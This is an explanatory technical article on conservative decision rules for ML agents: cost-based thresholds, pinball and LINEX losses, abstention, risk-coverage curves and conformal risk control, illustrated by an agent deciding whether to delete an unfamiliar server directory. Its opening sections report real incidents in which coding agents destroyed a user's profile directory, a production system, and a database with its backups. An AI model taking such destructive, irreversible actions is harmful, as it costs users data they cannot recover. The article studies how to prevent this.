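# Conservative Decision Rules for Machine Learning Systems in Unfamiliar Situations with Irreversible Risk

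## The basic concepts and a running example

Conservative decision rules are procedures that steer a machine learning system towards a cautious action when it meets a situation unlike those it was trained on and a mistake could do lasting damage. Depending on the rule, the system leaves things as they are, hands the decision to a person, or delays the decision. The ideas come from statistics, reinforcement learning and AI safety research. They matter more in practice now that agents (programs built on language models) run commands on real computers with little supervision.

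Suppose one such agent is freeing disk space on a company's server. It finds a directory it does not recognise. The name matches nothing in its records, and the directory has no documentation or backup. If the directory is obsolete, deleting it gains 10 points for the freed space. If some program or person still uses it, deleting it loses 990 points. Leaving it alone scores 0 either way. The agent estimates that the directory is obsolete with probability p.

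| | Directory is obsolete (probability p) | Directory is in use (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −990 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, an August 2026 news story from Tom's Hardware, retells a developer's Reddit post about an agent that ran on a model from Anthropic. The developer had asked for a backup. The agent put it in the wrong place and, while trying to clean up, deleted the user's whole profile directory, which it had mistaken for the temporary copy.

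### From a probability to an action

A decision rule maps what a system observes and believes to an action. The mathematician Abraham Wald gave the idea its modern form between 1939 and 1950, according to *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020). His framework has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a loss function that measures how bad each action is in each state. Rules can be compared by the losses they lead to. "Delete if p is above one half" is a decision rule, and so is "never delete a directory that someone else created", which does not depend on p.

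A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed. In the directory example, the losses are asymmetric because a wrong deletion loses 990, while wrongly keeping an obsolete directory forgoes only 10.

The most common rule picks the action with the highest expected value, meaning the average payoff weighted by probability. For deletion this is

10p − 990(1 − p) = 1000p − 990.

The expected value of deleting is −40 at p = 0.95, even though the agent would be right 19 times out of 20, and +5 at p = 0.995. It is positive only when p is above 0.99.

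Statisticians call an action that minimises expected loss "Bayes optimal". Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that this optimality is subjective, because it takes the system's beliefs as given and does not measure how well they match reality. An agent that assigns p = 0.999 to a directory full of live payroll data will delete it, and the deletion will be Bayes optimal.

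Whether p can be trusted therefore matters a great deal. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the agent assigns a p of 0.995 to each of 1,000 directories and is perfectly calibrated, 995 of them are obsolete. Deleting all 1,000 then gains 9,950 and loses 4,950, a net gain of 5,000. If only 970 are obsolete, the agent is overconfident by 2.5 percentage points, and the same deletions gain 9,700 and lose 29,700, a net loss of 20,000.

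Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Neither number matches how often the model is right at that confidence, but a cut-off between them separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Good calibration can also mislead, because it is a property of averages. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, which she cannot learn from its average reliability. Similarly, an agent may be very well calibrated across thousands of ordinary cache folders, but its confidence may be far off for the one odd directory.

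A maintenance agent makes many such choices in a row, and each may change what it finds next. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every state the agent might reach. Learning theorists usually score a policy by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy. Suppose 95 of 100 directories are obsolete, and the reference is an administrator who knows which ones, deletes only those, and earns 950. An agent that leaves everything alone earns 0, so its regret is 950. An agent that deletes everything earns 950 − 4,950 = −4,000, so its regret is 4,950. Regret therefore measures losses from excessive caution as well as from recklessness. The reference is often the best possible policy, but it can also be a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that shows the agent what to do when asked. Mentors may be fallible.

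### Unfamiliar inputs and kinds of uncertainty

Most machine learning systems learn by finding the predictor with the lowest average loss on a set of training examples. It is reasonable to expect a similar average loss on new cases as long as they come from the same source as the training examples. Distribution shift is a change between the conditions of training and those of use. An input unlike the training examples is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution".

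Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface with only mugs and ingredients, then one day finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three possibilities equally well. The maintenance agent can face the same problem. Suppose that on every server in its training, any directory untouched for 90 days was obsolete. The rule "untouched for 90 days means obsolete" and the same rule with an exception for annual tax records fit that history equally well. The two rules differ only on a server with tax records, where the agent already has to choose what to do.

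Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is epistemic, and uncertainty from chance variation is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the meaning of the word, while studying a fair coin does not reveal how it will land. The agent's doubt about whether a program currently uses the directory is epistemic, since the answer already exists. Whether a disk will fail next month, so that someone needs the old files in the directory, is largely aleatoric.

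Whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although textbooks often leave out this condition. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small construction. All training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the label in another region, which the training never samples. However many training examples a learner collects, it remains exactly as unsure about the unsampled region as it was at the start, but a single observation there would settle the label. The paper therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove. The uncertainty about the directory fits the second description well. Another million records of ordinary cache folders would barely change p, but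 checking the list of running processes or asking the colleague who made the directory might resolve the matter in a minute.

A model can therefore have low confidence in a case that is not unfamiliar. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish ambiguous inputs, which lie close to the boundary between two classes, from novel inputs, which lie far from all the training data. A directory that looks half like a cache and half like a project folder is ambiguous, while one in a format the agent has never seen is novel. The agent may still produce a confident p for the novel directory.

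The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have several incompatible mathematical definitions, and Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead. They measure uncertainty as the loss a system should expect from the action that is best given its beliefs. In the directory example, suppose that wrongly deleting has a loss of 990 and wrongly keeping has a loss of 10, each relative to the better choice. If p is the probability that deleting is correct, keeping has an expected loss of 10p, deleting has an expected loss of 990(1 − p), and the uncertainty is the smaller of the two. It is 5 at p = 0.5 and peaks at 9.9 when p = 0.99, so by this measure the agent's ignorance matters most when it is, in the everyday sense, nearly sure that deleting is correct.

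### Three reasons for caution

The agent has three reasons to hold back from deleting the unrecognised directory. A wrong deletion would do serious damage, nobody could reverse it, and the agent has no good grounds for trusting its own p. People tend to lump these reasons together as "risky", but each can hold without the other two, and they call for different remedies.

*Cost alone.* The agent considers deleting a search index that a web shop may still need. It has handled thousands of such indexes and knows that 3% are in use. The index can be fully restored from a copy stored elsewhere, but restoring it takes the shop offline for a day, at a cost of 990. Because the 3% estimate is reliable and the deletion is reversible, the only reason for caution is this cost.

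Real accidents show that damage can be severe without being permanent. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent cleaning up duplicates erased the production system of its user, Grigorev, who eventually recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. Backups within an agent's reach are weak protection, because the agent can delete them too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, describes an agent that destroyed the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups.

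An action can be irreversible but familiar and nearly harmless. For example, the agent deletes the debug log of a finished test. Nobody can recreate the log, but the agent knows from long experience that someone asks for such a log about one time in twenty. When that happens, the person loses two minutes.

Plaut also distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones. If a report is permanently lost but its author rewrites it from notes, the loss is irreversible, but the author has repaired the damage. In research on these rules, "catastrophe" means an irreparable error, one whose damage no later good performance can make up for. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A catastrophe in this sense can be smaller than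 a society-wide disaster, such as a serious medical error.

The agent's confidence can be unreliable even when its mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose it sorts unfamiliar directories under headings for a weekly list. A wrong heading is a minor annoyance that one click corrects. The agent gives its choices a probability of 0.9, but it has never seen directories like these, so that number may be unreliable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use weather forecasting as a comparison. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess based on hardly any data.

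This last reason may add nothing once p is known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, common among Bayesians, that a system forced to decide now may not need to know the source of its uncertainty. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an experienced agent knows that 90% of directories of a certain sort are obsolete. A newcomer is unsure which of two server types it is on, and considers them equally likely. On type A all such directories are obsolete, and on type B 80% are. Both agents have p = 0.9, so deletion has an expected value of −90 for both, and both should leave the directory alone.

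The difference appears when the agent can check the server type before it acts. Half the time, the newcomer finds type A, deletes the directory safely and gains 10. Otherwise it leaves the directory alone, so the check has an expected value of 5. The experienced agent already knows the frequency and gains nothing from the same check. The example also gives the newcomer exact probabilities for what it doesn't know, which real systems often lack. On an unfamiliar server, it may have no sound basis for treating the two types as equally likely, or for assuming that there are only two.

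### Why standard learning needs recoverable errors

The maintenance agent could learn a better p from experience by deleting directories, noting what breaks, and adjusting. Much of learning theory describes a refined version of this. In online learning, where the learner's score counts from the first step, most algorithms with formal guarantees in effect try all possible behaviours and keep the ones that work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this approach assumes no single mistake does too much harm.

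The assumption takes different forms. In the standard online model, the learner's actions have no permanent effect on the world. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards in an environment that its actions change, allows lasting effects. But its guarantees typically require either that the learner can recover from any state it enters or that the environment resets at the start of each episode, as a video game does after the player loses a life. For the maintenance agent, a reset would mean restoring the whole server from a snapshot after every attempt.

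The usual measure of success also hides the problem. Theorists ask that average regret per step shrink towards zero over time. A single loss of 990, spread over a million decisions, adds less than a thousandth of a point to the average, so a learner can incur many such losses and still meet this standard. Averaging makes sense if the million decisions take place, but if the deleted directory held the only copy of the customer records and the company closes, there are no later decisions to average over. Some definitions of regret hide even more, because they compare the learner with the reference policy only on states the learner has reached. An agent that has wrecked the server then counts as a success from that point on, since no policy could do better from there.

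Developers could confine trial and error to a test server where every deletion is reversible. That helps, but the test server holds only the kinds of directory its builders thought of, and a general-purpose agent will eventually encounter other kinds outside it. The agent can't rely on trial and error there, because learning by trial alone provably fails when mistakes are irreversible.

Under the simplest rule for an unfamiliar situation with irreversible risk, the system still calculates expected value, but the unequal losses set its threshold for acting. The next rules have the system withhold the action when confidence is low, pass it to a person, or wait until more is known. Further rules have it rank actions by a pessimistic estimate, avoid unprecedented events, or ask a mentor for help while it is still learning.

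## How unequal losses set the threshold for acting

The threshold of 0.99 in the directory example comes entirely from the payoffs. Suppose an action has a probability p of being right. It gains B if it is right and loses C if it is wrong, while doing nothing scores 0. The expected value of acting is

pB − (1 − p)C.

Acting beats doing nothing when this is positive. Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, so the system should act only if

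p > C/(B + C).

With B = 10 and C = 990, the threshold is 990/1000 = 0.99. B = 1 and C = 99 give the same threshold, because only the ratio matters. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard treatment in machine learning, covers cases in which doing nothing also has consequences. In these cases, C is how much worse deleting is than keeping when the directory is in use, and B is how much better deleting is than keeping when it is obsolete. If keeping an obsolete directory loses 30 points because the disk fills up and nightly jobs fail, B rises from 10 to 40 and the threshold falls to 990/1030, or about 0.96.

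Developers can easily get B and C wrong by counting the same effect twice. Elkan gives the example of a public dataset on German bank loans, where the cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank has the same money after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal. A developer would make the same mistake by giving deletion 10 points for the freed space and also subtracting 10 points for keeping an obsolete directory. B would then be 20 and the threshold about 0.98. At p = 0.985 the agent would delete the directory, although the true expected value of deleting it is −5.

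The stakes can also differ from case to case. Elkan describes a card company that loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. With these figures, the company should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. It should refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate. Similarly, the agent needs a higher threshold for acting on a directory that might hold payroll records than on one that might hold thumbnails.

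The rule is risk-neutral: it ranks actions by their average payoff and ignores how widely the payoffs vary. At p = 0.991, deleting has an expected value of +1, so the agent deletes, even though it will lose 990 points about nine times in a thousand. The threshold depends only on the sizes of the possible gain and loss. Irreversibility therefore raises it only if someone has included the resulting harm in C, and it is the same whether p rests on long experience or on a guess. Risk-averse criteria, by contrast, give bad outcomes extra weight.

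### Estimating a quantity

Some decisions require a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose the agent has to choose a, the number of days of backups to keep, and let Y be the age in days of the oldest backup anyone will ask for. If a is less than Y, someone will need a backup that no longer exists, whereas if a is greater than Y, the surplus backups waste some disk space.

The best choice of a depends on the loss function. It is the mean of Y under squared error and the median under absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that scoring a forecast with a loss it wasn't made for can be misleading. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process behind the prices and always gave the true mean, while another always answered 0.05. The constant answer had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the prices were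 skewed and their median was far below their mean. Asking an agent for its "best estimate" is therefore incomplete unless the agent also knows the loss.

The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, charges a different rate per unit on each side:

q(Y − a) if a is too low, and (1 − q)(a − Y) if a is too high,

where q is between 0 and 1. At q = 0.99, each missing day costs 99 times as much as each surplus day. Raising a slightly saves q if Y is above a and costs 1 − q if Y is below it. These effects balance when the probability that Y is below a equals q, so the best estimate is the q-quantile of Y. If a missing day costs C and a surplus day costs B, then q = C/(B + C), the same formula as before.

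The linear-exponential loss, or LINEX, penalises large errors on the dangerous side much more heavily. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, writes it as

exp(ψ(a − Y)) − ψ(a − Y) − 1,

where a negative ψ makes underestimates more costly. At ψ = −0.2, keeping 10 days too few costs 4.4 and keeping 10 days too many costs 1.1. For errors of 30 days, the costs are 396 and 5. The best estimate is

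a = −(1/ψ) log E[exp(−ψY)],

where E denotes the average over the agent's beliefs about Y. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), this equals the mean minus ψ times half the variance.

Suppose the agent's beliefs about Y follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 days. The table gives the best number of days to keep for two values of the standard deviation, which measures how unsure the agent is.

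| Loss function | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 100 |
| Pinball, q = 0.99 | 123 | 147 |
| LINEX, ψ = −0.2 | 110 | 140 |

Both asymmetric losses move the estimate to the safer side. When the standard deviation of the agent's belief distribution doubles, the safety margin doubles under pinball loss and quadruples under LINEX. The agent gets this larger margin in an unfamiliar case only if it becomes less certain. If it wrongly keeps the narrow distribution, neither loss increases the margin.

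### In the training loss or in the threshold

A developer who trains a model on past directories can weight each in-use directory 99 times as heavily as an obsolete one in the training loss. The agent then deletes a directory whenever the model's output is above 0.5. Alternatively, the developer can train with an ordinary loss and apply the 0.99 threshold to the resulting probability.

In theory the two methods agree. If the true probability is p, a model that perfectly minimises the weighted version of a standard loss outputs

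p/(p + 99(1 − p)).

At p = 0.99 the weighted output is exactly 0.5, so both methods delete the same directories. The developer should not combine them, because applying a threshold of 0.99 to the weighted output would require a true probability of about 0.9999.

*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, shows the size of this mistake in a comparison on nine datasets from areas such as fraud detection and credit scoring. It measures cost savings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating every case alike. A plainly trained neural network scored 0.12 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.41 with thresholds based on each case's costs. With weighted training, the network scored 0.40 with the 0.5 threshold but only 0.13 with the cost-based thresholds, because its outputs were no longer calibrated probabilities.

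The methods can also differ when the model is too simple to fit the truth. If its only input is a directory's age, it must misjudge some directories, and weighting the training loss shifts those mistakes towards keeping directories. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. With enough data, estimating first and optimising afterwards gives lower regret if the truth is among the models under consideration, but building the decision's loss into the estimation does better if it is not.

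Large neural networks can often fit every training example, which leaves no training errors to trade off. Weights that make some errors count more than others may then stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had largely vanished, even on unfamiliar inputs such as pictures of other objects and random noise. Some ways of restraining the network's parameters restored part of the effect, but its size then depended on a setting unrelated to how harmful each kind of error is. A developer therefore can't assume that a heavily weighted training loss will make a network cautious in unfamiliar cases.

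Weighting errors during training can even make a network learn less. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training models to read chest X-rays when missed pneumonia counts 99 times as much as other errors. One applied the weights during training, and the other trained without them and adjusted the outputs for them afterward. Adjusting afterward gave a lower average loss even when the loss was weighted, at 0.749 against 0.805. The improvement in final diagnoses was smaller, and for two of the four conditions studied there was none on average.

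Their explanation is that a training loss affects both how a model chooses and how much it gains from learning. In the directory example, the ideal output under the weighted loss is 0.01 at p = 0.5 and only 0.04 at p = 0.8. A network trained with that loss therefore gains little from learning to tell such directories apart, although the difference may help it recognise the safe ones later.

For a flexible model, then, the better default is to train without weighting errors by their losses and to use the losses afterwards to set the threshold, as Elkan recommended in 2001 for the simpler methods of the time. The developer can also change the threshold without retraining the model, for example by raising it if the agent moves to a server where a wrong deletion does ten times as much harm. But the agent's caution then depends on whether the estimated probability p is accurate.

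### When the stated probability is wrong

In the earlier example of 1,000 deletions, an agent that states a p of 0.995 but is right only 97% of the time loses an average of 20 points per deletion instead of gaining 5. High stakes magnify small errors like this because the expected value of acting is (B + C) times p minus the threshold. In this example, each percentage point of error in p changes the expected value by 10 points. If a wrong deletion lost only 10 points, the same overconfidence would lower the expected value by only half a point and rarely change the decision.

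Calibration is also hardest to check at the high confidence levels the rule requires. Suppose a developer reviews 50 past cases in which the agent was at least 99% sure. Even if the agent is right only 97% of the time, there is a 22% chance that the review finds no mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 cases without a single error. A threshold of 0.9999 requires about 30,000. These cases must also resemble the ones the agent will face, and there may be no such cases for a truly unfamiliar directory.

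Language models have often been overconfident when they claim to be nearly certain. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models to estimate quantities and give ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it 65% of the time. Widening them with a statistical correction raised this to 99%. The gap may be a different size when the agent judges directories, but even a far smaller one would make its deletions do more harm than good on average.

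An agent may be especially unreliable when it rates its own proposals. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports tests in which models gave a confidence for each of four answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged about 135% to 243% when the answers appeared to come from the user, and about 198% to 315% when they appeared to come from the model itself. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's confidence in a deletion it has just suggested.

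A perfectly calibrated classifier can still give the same probability to cases with different odds. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls the resulting error "grouping loss". Suppose 1,000 directories all have a perfectly calibrated p of 0.995, but 900 are ordinary caches, one of which is in use, and 100 are unusual directories, four of which are in use. Deleting everything gains 5,000 points. Deleting only the ordinary caches gains 8,000, because deleting the unusual directories loses an average of 30 points each.

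If a model's probabilities are wrong but it still ranks cases correctly, a developer can search for the cut-off with the lowest total loss on past cases. Elkan suggested this for a simple type of classifier whose probabilities tend to be too extreme. The search requires past cases with known outcomes, including enough rare, high-loss mistakes to locate the cut-off.

### Who sets the losses, and what if they have no limit

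The formula computes a threshold from a loss ratio, but someone has to supply the ratio. Autor and colleagues note that the engineer of a diagnostic system might use the preferences of the doctors, the hospital or the engineer's own employer. The choice also affects when the maintenance agent acts. If the agent's vendor counts only the 190 points the vendor would lose when an angry client leaves, the threshold is 190/200 = 0.95. At p = 0.96 the agent would delete, and the client would lose 30 points on average.

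Past spending is a poor basis for the ratio because it does not measure the harm of each kind of error. Cressie cites an Australian insurance executive's statement that 3% of spending on disasters such as floods goes to prevention and 97% to clean-up. From this split, he proposes predicting a river's peak height at the 0.97 quantile to help decide on evacuations. If governments spent more on prevention, this method would give a lower, less cautious estimate, even if an unexpected flood would be just as harmful. For LINEX, *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) lists several ways to choose the asymmetry, including asking experts, but finds no general guidance.

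Estimating the loss from typical accidents can also set the threshold too low. Suppose 99% of wrong deletions lose 90 points, but 1% lose 90,090. The average loss is 990, so the right threshold is 0.99. A developer who has seen only the ordinary accidents would set C at 90 and the threshold at 0.90.

As C grows, the threshold approaches 1, and if the possible loss is infinite, the agent should not delete unless p is exactly 1. But if leaving the disk full also has a tiny chance of causing an infinite loss, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, and the rule cannot rank them.

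Expected loss can be infinite even when every individual loss is finite. Suppose the age of the oldest backup anyone will need still averages 100 days but follows an exponential distribution, which makes very high ages more likely than a normal distribution does. The 0.99 quantile is then about 461 days. But under LINEX with ψ = −0.2, the expected loss is infinite however many days the agent chooses, because the penalty grows faster than the probabilities shrink.

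A developer can avoid this by capping the loss, but the cap then largely determines how cautious the agent is. With a gain of 10 for a correct deletion, a cap of 9,990 gives a threshold of 0.999, and a cap of 99,990 gives 0.9999.

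## Abstaining when confidence is too low

In the directory example, the agent can always leave the directory alone. Other tasks require an answer, and any answer may be wrong. Suppose the maintenance agent has to label each directory "obsolete" or "in use" in an inventory that clean-up scripts rely on. If it labels a directory "obsolete" by mistake, the scripts may delete files that are still needed. If it labels one "in use" by mistake, useless files stay on the disk for years. The agent can abstain if it is also allowed to leave the entry blank.

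### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern recognition system should abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right label scores +1, a wrong one −4 and a blank entry 0. With B = 1 and C = 4, the earlier threshold C/(B + C) is 0.8, so the agent should leave the entry blank unless its most likely label has a probability above 0.8 of being right. If a wrong label scores −L instead, the threshold is L/(1 + L).

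Chow's own version assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a right answer and a fixed value d to abstaining. The expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system answers if 1 − p is less than d. In the inventory, a blank entry scores 1 point less than a right label and a wrong label scores 5 points less, so d is 1/5 and the threshold for p is again 0.8.

With two labels, the agent writes "obsolete" if the probability that a directory is obsolete is above 0.8, writes "in use" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent does not need the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same label. If abstaining were more than half as bad as an error, the agent would never abstain, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

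The rule also works when some errors do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form: the system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 99 for a wrong "obsolete", 1 for a wrong "in use" and 0.5 for abstaining. If a directory is obsolete with probability 0.9, the expected loss is 9.9 for "obsolete" and 0.9 for "in use", so the agent abstains. It answers "in use" only when the probability that the directory is obsolete is below 0.5, and "obsolete" only when that probability is above about 0.995.

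### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is its error rate if all errors count equally. Suppose the agent labels ten directories and a developer later finds out which labels were right. The table ranks the ten cases by the agent's confidence. Each row shows what happens if the agent answers that case and all those above it.

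| Confidence | Label | Coverage | Selective risk | Total score (+1, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% | 4 |
| 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 17% | 1 |
| 0.75 | right | 70% | 14% | 2 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% | −2 |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% | −1 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% | −5 |

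With a threshold of 0.8, the agent labels six directories and scores 1 point, while labelling all ten would score −5. Stopping after four would have scored 4, but the agent could not have predicted that, and a label with a confidence of 0.88 was worth giving because it was above the threshold.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It is jagged with only ten cases, but with thousands of cases and a good confidence score it rises smoothly. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. In this example the area is about 0.13. It would be 0.06 if the three wrong labels had the lowest confidence, and about 0.30 if the ranking were random.

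A developer who can't set a penalty for a blank entry can instead fix a maximum selective risk and answer as many cases as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of strategy is optimal for both, and for Chow's version with a fixed penalty. The strategy is to choose the best answer for each case, rank the cases by expected loss, and answer those below a cut-off, which differs between the versions. In the table, a maximum risk of 15% allows seven labels, and a minimum coverage of 60% requires six.

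A limit on average risk is a poor safeguard for irreversible actions, because many safe cases can keep the average low even when some actions are dangerous. Suppose 90 directories each have a 0.5% chance of being in use, and ten others each have a 40% chance. Deleting all 100 gives an expected error rate of about 4.5%, within a limit of 5%. But with the original payoffs of +10 for a correct deletion and −990 for a wrong one, deleting each of the ten doubtful directories loses 390 points on average. Under Chow's rule with these payoffs, the system would abstain from deleting those ten.

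### Ambiguous cases and outliers

A system may abstain because a case is ambiguous between two answers or because it is novel. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, a philosophical study of such systems, Schuster (2024) calls novel cases outliers. A photo of a cat is an outlier for a dog-breed classifier, and none of the classifier's possible answers is right. A photo of a husky in the snow may also be an outlier if all the training photos were taken in summer, even though "husky" is a possible answer.

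A confidence score can detect the ambiguous case and miss the outlier. Suppose the agent estimates the probability that a directory is obsolete from the number of days since anyone used it:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.05(days − 90))).

For a directory 90 days old, the formula gives a probability p of 0.5 that it is obsolete, and the agent abstains. At 150 days, p is 0.95. If a faulty copy wipes a directory's dates, the server reports the default date of 1 January 1970, more than 20,000 days ago. The formula then gives a p so close to 1 that the computer cannot tell them apart, so the agent labels the directory "obsolete" however high the threshold is, even though no directory in its training data was more than 400 days old. This happens because the formula measures how far a case lies from the boundary between the two labels, and an outlier can lie very far from that boundary. Many classifiers have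 a related problem. They divide 100% of the probability among the labels they know, so a classifier that knows only dog breeds has to label a cat as one of them.

A separate outlier check would catch the 1970 directory, since its age is far outside the training range. It would miss the 90-day directory, which is ambiguous but not unusual, so the agent needs a confidence check too. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system with an outlier check, which gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data.

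Schuster notes that a developer can usually find outliers from the inputs alone. Finding ambiguous cases requires the right answers and often the trained model too. An outlier check can therefore run before the classifier, while a confidence threshold has to come after it. A third design trains the classifier to give "abstain" as one more answer, using examples, such as cats and blurry photos, that people have labelled "abstain". The classifier learns about the kinds of outlier its developers thought to collect, but may not recognise others.

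Errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, so *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. This would help an agent that is overconfident mainly when it answers "obsolete", but not with the 1970 directory, whose p exceeds any threshold below 1.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Conformal risk control is a family of methods that choose a cut-off from past cases, as Elkan suggested, but add a statistical guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies it to language models that extract names, answer questions or classify text.

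The developer sets aside cases with known answers that played no part in training, and picks a target error rate and a list of candidate thresholds. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer takes the error rate among the cases above it and adds a safety margin for chance. In the simplest version the margin is

√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of cases above the threshold and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. If the total is within the target, the developer tries the next lower threshold. At the first failure the search stops, and the system uses the last threshold that passed.

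The table works through an example with a target of 5% and δ = 10%.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate | Margin | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 4.9% | passes |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% | passes |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 90 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 5.2% | fails |

The system will answer when its confidence is at least 0.95. If many developers chose a threshold this way, each using their own sample, at most 10% of them would get one whose true selective risk was above 5%. The guarantee does not require calibrated confidence. A score that ranks cases badly leads to a stricter threshold or to none.

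Strict targets need a lot of data. Even with no errors, this margin requires about 600 cases for a 5% target and about 15,000 for a 1% target. More refined margins need fewer. Kotte compared three methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict target. The simple margin gave a usable threshold for 51 of them, and the best method gave one for 80.

The guarantee applies to the average over answered cases, not to any one directory. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, and this assumption fails for an unfamiliar directory. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another and missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

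### How much a system must abstain

A simple calculation shows in advance how much abstention a target requires. Suppose a system would get a share μ of all cases wrong and the target is α. At best, every case it abstains on would have been an error. If it abstains on a share a, the remaining errors may make up at most α(1 − a) of all cases, so

μ ≤ a + α(1 − a), and therefore a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

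If a system errs on 30% of cases, it must abstain on at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of all cases to reduce the error rate among its answers to 5%. This minimum assumes that it abstains only on cases it would get wrong. Out of 100 cases, it would avoid 26 of its 30 errors and make the other four among its 74 answers, for an error rate close to 5%.

This bound was already standard. Kotte adds a sharper version for losses that never reach 1, in which the denominator is M − α, where M is the worst possible loss. Kotte recommends calculating the bound before anything else, since no choice of threshold or margin can bring the abstention rate below it. In Kotte's tests, a large model that picked out names in news text had an average loss of 24%, so a 10% target required it to abstain on at least 15.6% of texts. A small model with an average loss of 42% had to abstain on at least 35.6%.

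Real systems have to abstain more than this because their confidence does not rank errors perfectly. The ten labels above also have a 30% error rate, but one wrong label has the fifth-highest confidence, so the agent has to drop six labels to get the error rate below 5%. A better confidence score can bring the abstention rate down from 60% toward 26%. Going below 26% requires a system that makes fewer errors.

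### Why language models guess

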